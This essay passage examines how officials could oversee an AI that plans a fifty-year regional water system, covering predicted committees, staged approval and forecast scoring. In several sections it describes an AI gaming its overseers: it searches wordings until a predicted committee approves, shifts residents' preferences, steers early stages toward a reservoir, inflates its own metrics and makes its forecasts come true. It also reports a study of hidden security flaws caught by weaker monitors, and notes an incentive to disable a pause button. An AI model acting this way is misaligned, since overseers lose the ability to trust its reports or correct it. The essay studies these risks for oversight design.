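Some people have suggested that an AI that can predict how a human committee would judge a proposal could treat the prediction as feedback, without the committee having to meet. It could do this for thousands of decisions a day. Supporters add that nobody can bribe, exhaust or flatter a hypothetical committee.

The AI could still search for wording that wins the committee over. Suppose 1 percent of the possible ways to present a bad plan would get it approved. If the AI tries 500 wordings at random on its predicted committee, it has a better than 99 percent chance of finding one that works. The members of a real committee would notice if the AI tested 500 wordings on them.

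To check the AI's predictions, the region would have to convene real committees for some decisions. The AI could record a prediction for every decision before a random draw selects which ones go to a committee. If ten committees in a row agreed with the AI, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent. After sixty in a row, it would probably be below 5 percent. The region would have to keep sampling, because people's values change and the AI may behave differently once it detects that testing has ended.

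Even a perfectly accurate prediction of the committee's verdict does badly on most of the tests of joint authorship. It passes one, since a committee with different values would lead to a different prediction. But members can't contribute their own proposals, such as storing winter water underground, because the AI considers only what it thinks of on their behalf. They can't refuse the plan because they haven't received it, and they can't say what they gave up because they never had to choose.

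An AI's prediction of what people would decide is evidence about their decision, and the AI could reasonably use it to discard plans that they would certainly reject. But the prediction isn't participation, because the people it describes have done nothing. A very accurate opinion poll would have the same weakness if it replaced an election. It might predict the winner correctly every time, but the winner would hold office without anyone having voted, and there would be no campaign during which people could change their minds.

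A prediction of people's judgments is also limited by what those people know. If the real officials would only guess about the groundwater in year thirty, an accurate prediction reproduces their guess. The AI could instead predict what they would say after ten years of study, but that again relies on idealised preferences, and nobody can check the result.

### When the AI changes what people want

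The original assistance game treats a person's goals as fixed, but a real AI could change them as well as learn them. Russell calls the plasticity of human preferences one of the major philosophical problems for this approach, because a machine could satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them. Neth notes that an AI might have an incentive to change a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that an off switch wouldn't solve this problem.

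An example with numbers from the off-switch game shows how strong an AI's incentive to change people's goals can be. Say a large reservoir is worth +10 if the residents want one and −10 if they don't, and the AI thinks there is a 0.6 probability that they do. Building it at once has an expected value of 2. Suppose a year of briefings would have an even chance of persuading the residents if they don't want it. After the briefings, the probability that they want the reservoir is 0.8, and building it has an expected value of 6. The AI could have expected the same value at the start by asking someone who never errs whether the residents wanted the reservoir, and building it only if the answer was yes. But the briefings teach the AI nothing about what the residents originally wanted. If it then asks for their approval, they will probably give it sincerely.

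This can happen without any intention to manipulate. The AI might infer from a few early complaints that residents care mainly about price, so it puts prices on every meter and at the top of every report. Residents start to talk about prices, write in about them and vote on them. Ten years later, the AI has excellent evidence for its first guess, and few residents still defend the river, which the AI rarely mentioned. The AI would score high on a test of how well it predicts residents' preferences.

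Choosing which preferences the AI should serve is hard. If it serves people's initial preferences, it must ignore an official's later discovery that cheap water would empty the aquifer. If it serves their final preferences, it benefits from every change it causes. It might serve the preferences people would have developed without it, but nobody can observe those directly, and they would not reflect what people had rightly learned from the AI.

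The region could at least estimate how much the AI has changed what residents want. Suppose 40 percent of residents in each of two similar towns want the large reservoir. For two years, one town gets briefings from the AI and the other from the region's engineers. Support rises to 60 percent in the first town and 45 percent in the second. If nothing else differed between the towns, the AI's briefings account for about 15 of the 20 points. Some of those 15 points may come from good arguments that the engineers missed. To find out, the region could show people in the second town the AI's arguments, together with the engineers' replies, and see how many change their minds.

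## Deciding in stages and judging success by tested predictions

The officials could approve three years of work, see what happened and then decide about the next few years, instead of relying on AI to help them judge a whole fifty-year plan. They still couldn't evaluate a forecast for year thirty, but less would depend on it at any one time.

### A plan in five stages

In a staged commitment, people approve only the next part of a plan and keep the ability to stop or turn back. The water plan might look like this:

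| Years | What the officials approve | What must be true by the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Repairs to leaking mains and a small price rise | The mains leak a quarter less, and no household has lost its supply over an unpaid bill |
| 4–8 | Underground storage at one site, and hourly meters in one town that volunteers | The site gives back at least 70 percent of the water it takes in, and the town votes to keep the meters |
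| 9–15 | More storage sites, and five-year leases of farmers' water rights | Groundwater is no lower than in year 3 |
| 16–30 | The reservoir, if the region still needs it | The river keeps its minimum flow every August |
| 31–50 | A lasting division of water between towns and farms, with a review every five years | Towns and farms both get their agreed share in dry years |

The early stages are easy to reverse. The region can lower a price or take the meters out of one town, and farmers who lease out their water rights get them back. The officials hold off on the reservoir, which nobody can undo, until they have fifteen years of evidence.

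The plan should lapse at each review date unless the officials renew it, since a busy council could otherwise let it continue by doing nothing. The officials should write the criteria before the stage begins, because an official who has defended the plan in public will later be tempted to settle for whatever it achieved.

Fixed limits apply to every plan, whoever proposes it. The officials might decide that the aquifer must always hold at least half its present water, that the river must keep a minimum flow in August, and that nobody may flood land without a separate public vote. They can debate these limits at length once, and comparing a gauge reading with a limit afterwards takes much less skill than checking a plan. But like any list of conditions, these limits don't cover harms that nobody thought of.

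### What the reviews would miss

The three measures each looked harmless, but together they drained the aquifer by 7 million cubic metres a year, starting in year five. By the review in year eight, the region would have lost 12 percent of its 175 million cubic metres of stored water, which a few dry winters could also explain. By year fifteen it would have lost 40 percent and failed the criterion for that stage. If the officials had only the fixed limit, they would find out halfway through year eighteen, with about twelve years of water left. Staging can therefore catch a slow harm, but only late and only if someone measures the right thing.

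Deciding in stages works less well when a harm stays hidden. Suppose the repair crews line the mains with a cheap plastic that turns brittle after 35 years. Reviewers in years 3, 8, 15 and 30 would find the pipes in good order, and by the time the first pipe cracked, the whole network would have the same lining.

For the reservoir, only the review before construction can prevent harm. In year thirty the officials may learn that the region never needed it, but they can't bring back the valley. They have to judge an irreversible step on forecasts, so the evaluation gap returns where a mistake would do the most harm.

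The officials could also approve five sensible steps that lead to a result they would have rejected in year one. Once the region has laid large pipes towards the valley in stage three, a reservoir may be the cheapest way to continue. An AI aiming for the reservoir could arrange the earlier stages to bring this about. As a partial defence, the officials could ask the AI at every review where it expects the plan to end, and have their engineers cost an alternative that doesn't use the latest construction.

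### When the AI writes the report

The AI that plans the water system will probably also report on how well the plan worked. If nobody has decided what counts as success, it can pick whichever measure makes the plan look best.

Even when people agree on a measure of success, an AI can meet it without achieving what they wanted. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company you.com, argues in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* that people first need to agree on what "solved" means. In one example, a company tells an AI to raise customer satisfaction at a call centre, and the AI sends in a million bots that make short calls and give top ratings. Socher's own research used AI to design tax policies that would maximise equality multiplied by productivity. An AI could have done well on that measure while wrecking the environment or making everyone equally miserable. In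 the water office, an AI could meet the leakage target by lowering the pressure until upstairs taps ran dry. Socher wants specialists to look for such failures in advance.

A criterion also needs a comparison. The region could choose ten districts by lottery for the first repairs and repair ten others later. A wet winter would affect both groups, so the difference between them would be better evidence of the repairs' effect than the change since last year.

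Someone independent of the AI should do the measuring. A university or national agency could own the gauges, choose where they go and publish the raw readings before the AI's report appears. It should keep some locations secret, because the AI could otherwise keep the readings high by pumping away from the wells it knows about. The officials would also have to plan for the measurements to continue for decades. Open Philanthropy notes that an agency may no longer reliably measure a quantity by the time a long-range forecast comes due, and that imprecise wording often makes old forecasts hard to assess. A forecast of "the average level in these twelve wells in September of year 30" could be checked, unlike one of "healthy groundwater", if the region had paid in advance for someone to read the wells.

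### Scoring predictions

With independent measurements, the officials can score the AI on predictions it made beforehand. The AI might give a 90 percent chance that leakage will fall by a quarter within three years. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The AI would score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if leakage falls by a quarter in that time and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

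This rule rewards honesty. If the AI believes the chance is 70 percent and reports 70 percent, it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90 percent to sound more convincing, it can expect a worse score of 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by misreporting its belief, and strictly proper if misreporting always makes the expected score worse.

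The officials should choose the questions, because an AI that chose its own could get an excellent score by picking easy ones, such as whether water will flow downhill. They should also compare its score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be like this one. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the plan is good, since the AI could earn one by correctly predicting that every farm in the valley would be ruined.

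### Predictions that change what happens

Scoring has a deeper problem when the forecaster can affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster can't, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. This assumption fails for the AI in the water office because people act on its forecasts.

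Suppose households hoard water when they hear that a shortage is likely, which makes a shortage more likely. If the AI forecasts a zero percent chance of a shortage, the real chance is 20 percent, and each percentage point it adds to the forecast adds half a point to the real chance. A forecast of 40 percent is therefore exactly right, and it gives the AI an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecast of zero gives it an expected score of 0.20, so the AI scores better by saying zero while believing 20 percent.

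Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this problem is general. When predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions, they find scoring rules that make the best report as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan also finds, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He constructs a simple class of rules that prevents this in his model of yes-or-no predictions.

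The officials could keep some forecasts sealed until the results are in, so that no household could react to them. But an AI that also runs the pumps can still make its own forecast come true, for example by drying out the river to fill a reservoir it predicted would be full. It would be safer to have one AI make the plan and an unrelated one make the scored forecasts.

Another difficulty is that forecasts for rejected plans go untested. An AI that prefers the reservoir could forecast its effects honestly but falsely claim that underground storage would almost certainly fail. The officials would then build the reservoir, and nobody would score the false forecast. Trying both options on a small scale, as in stage two, would expose some of these false claims.

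### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI has managed 300 pump repairs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The officials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. They would need about 3,000 repairs without a failure to lower that bound to 0.1 percent.

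The bound holds only for cases like the ones in the record. We can infer little from it about how the AI would design a reservoir, and nothing about whether the AI would keep behaving well if it had more power. As with seeded-flaw tests, the record covers only the kinds of error that could have shown up by now. After three years, for example, none of the AI's forty-year forecasts can be checked against its final outcome.

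Risks that build up over time are especially easy to miss. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the region has a 97 percent chance of avoiding one for the first three years, but about a one-in-three chance of suffering one within forty. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) note in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Some average the yearly figures and conclude that the risk over a century is also 1 percent, when it is 63.4 percent.

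Their study is one of the few to score forecasts over decades. In 1988 and 1997, experts and well-informed generalists estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 the researchers could score all the forecasts. Experts did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with longer time spans on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter forecasts.

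This gives the officials some reason to look at short-term scores. If the AI beats a simple rule on groundwater over three years but not on farm prices, its longer forecasts of farm prices probably deserve less trust. But the officials can't tell from this how much to trust the groundwater forecast for year forty. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they acknowledge small samples and a rushed schedule.

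### Adjusting how cautious the AI is

Fixed limits are hard to set at the right level. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that tightens or loosens control over an AI according to how often its actions turn out to be harmful. The AI suggests several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing, and rates how useful each one is. A group of weaker overseers also rates them. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

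U − λΔ,

where U is the AI's own rating, Δ is the total difference between the overseers' ratings of that action and of the default, and λ is the level of caution. The overseers don't have to agree on what would be best. It is enough that their ratings change when an action departs from the default in a way that matters.

The level of caution, λ, rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one. If people tolerate harm in 5 percent of cases, one harmful action raises λ by as much as nineteen safe ones lower it, so λ stays level when one action in twenty is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the rate people tolerate, even if an adversary chooses the situations the AI faces. The proof holds only if the default is harmless and the overseers rate every other action at least slightly differently from it.

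They tested the method on 300 real software problems. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution alongside a few random files from the project.

| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
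| Always take the most cautious solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the system solved far fewer problems than it did without oversight. With a target of 5 percent, it solved only slightly more than it would have by always choosing the cautious option. Some of the 29 percent it solved without oversight were sabotaged solutions that still passed the tests, so the real loss is smaller than it looks. In a text adventure game that tempts players to lie and do harm, a target of 15 percent cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward.

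The method could suit the water office's routine repairs, where harm shows up within days. It depends on someone observing each harm. Overman and Bayati show that if observations are delayed by up to D decisions, the guaranteed limit on the harm rate after t + 1 decisions rises by D/(t + 1). Suppose the AI makes one decision a month and some harms take forty years to appear, so D is 480. After fifty years and 600 decisions, the delay adds 80 percentage points to the limit, so the limit is almost useless. That addition would take 4,000 years to fall to one point.

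Doing nothing is not a harmless default for the region either, because the mains keep leaking. The method also controls how often harm happens, so the researchers themselves call it less suitable for very rare catastrophes. For example, a ruined aquifer would count as one harmful action in 600.

### Keeping people's options open

If the officials can't tell which plan is best for year thirty, they might at least want one that leaves people free to choose later. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI whose objective is to preserve and increase human power, meaning people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Unlike the AI in an assistance game, this one doesn't try to find out which goals people actually have.

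It measures a person's power W in bits:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where V(g) is the chance that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. A farmer who can be sure of either keeping his land or selling it has 1 bit. Squaring the chances makes unreliable options count for less, so a farmer with four options that each work half the time has 0 bits.

The AI combines everyone's power by adding up −2^(−W) over all the people affected, which gives the most weight to those with the least power. If the farmer loses his last choice and falls from 1 bit to 0, the total drops by 0.5. No other person who already has at least 1 bit can gain enough alone to offset that, but several people together can. Three town residents who each go from two sure options to four add 0.75. The smallholders would therefore have little protection against a plan that slightly widened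 the choices of each resident of a large town.

Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to ask for confirmation before it does anything irreversible, because acting would take away the person's chance to decide later. In one small model, where the person errs 10 percent of the time, the AI asks twice before it obeys. They also trained an AI in a simple simulated world where a locked door separated a person from her goal. In all five runs, the AI fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of her way without knowing her goal.

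They also identify some less welcome incentives. An AI that considered itself very helpful might disable its own pause button. It might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them achieve more. It could also gain more power than the people it serves by making discoveries that only it can understand, which would widen the evaluation gap.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of a revised objective from explicit axioms and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper. Under one of these axioms, a person's power depends on how many goals she can achieve and how reliably, but not on which goals they are, so being able to visit a family grave would count the same as any other single goal. The AI would also use its own model of the world to work out which options people will have in year thirty, so the officials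 couldn't check whether it had preserved those options.

### Trying out a goal before adopting it

The officials may want to change their goals as they learn from each stage. They need to be able to discuss possible changes without the AI treating their remarks as new instructions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a design for this called "branch and compare goals". The AI keeps working towards the goal that the responsible people have authorised, while the system creates separate branches with different goals and simulates where each would lead. People compare the results, may reject all of them, and record their reasons for any change. The working system adopts a new goal only after the body in charge has approved it.

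In their example, a community that first wants as much energy as possible looks at a branch that gives more weight to preserving land. Both branches use the same forecasting model, so the differences between them come from the goals. At the review in year eight, the water officials could compare a branch that puts the river first with one that puts cheap water first. This resembles giving two copies of the AI different briefs, except that the officials would use the comparison to find out what they want. Some forecasting errors would also matter less. If the model overestimates rainfall in both branches, it may still rank them correctly, but an error about groundwater may make the ranking wrong if only one branch relies on wells.

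Zhu and colleagues would check participants' understanding by asking them to explain the trade-off in an unfamiliar case and fairly describe a reason for the opposite choice. Participants can pass without agreeing with the final decision. The researchers acknowledge that branching takes time and delays changes, and that whoever selects the branches can steer people's preferences. They analysed two hypothetical cases, so there is no evidence yet that the design helps anyone decide.

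### The price of going slowly

If underground storage works, most towns will have waited eight years or more for it while the officials tested one site. Some good plans also work only as a whole. Suppose a storage scheme needs wells, a treatment plant and a pipeline. Each costs 10 million euros and is useless without the others, but together they are worth 60 million. A rule that every stage must pay for itself would end the scheme after the wells. The officials could instead judge the first stage by whether the wells perform as predicted, but they would then be committing to the whole scheme based on a forecast.

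Competitors may not wait either. A neighbouring region that shares the aquifer could pump more while the officials run their trials. AI companies face the same pressure from their rivals. Shared limits would remove some of this pressure if someone could enforce them.

A defender of deciding in stages can reply that waiting has its own value, which economists call option value. Suppose a reservoir costs 100 million euros and is worth 180 million if the climate turns dry but only 40 million if it stays wet, and the two are equally likely. Building now brings an average net gain of 10 million. If the officials wait five years, learn which climate they face and build only if it is dry, the average net gain rises to 30 million, even if the delay adds 20 million to the cost of building.

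The reply depends on the site being likely enough to stay available, and on five years of measurements being able to distinguish a drying climate from a run of dry years. If the neighbours have more than a two-in-three chance of taking the site first, the officials do better to build now. If the measurements can't make that distinction, the officials will face the same choice after five years with a more expensive reservoir, which would then lose 10 million on average.
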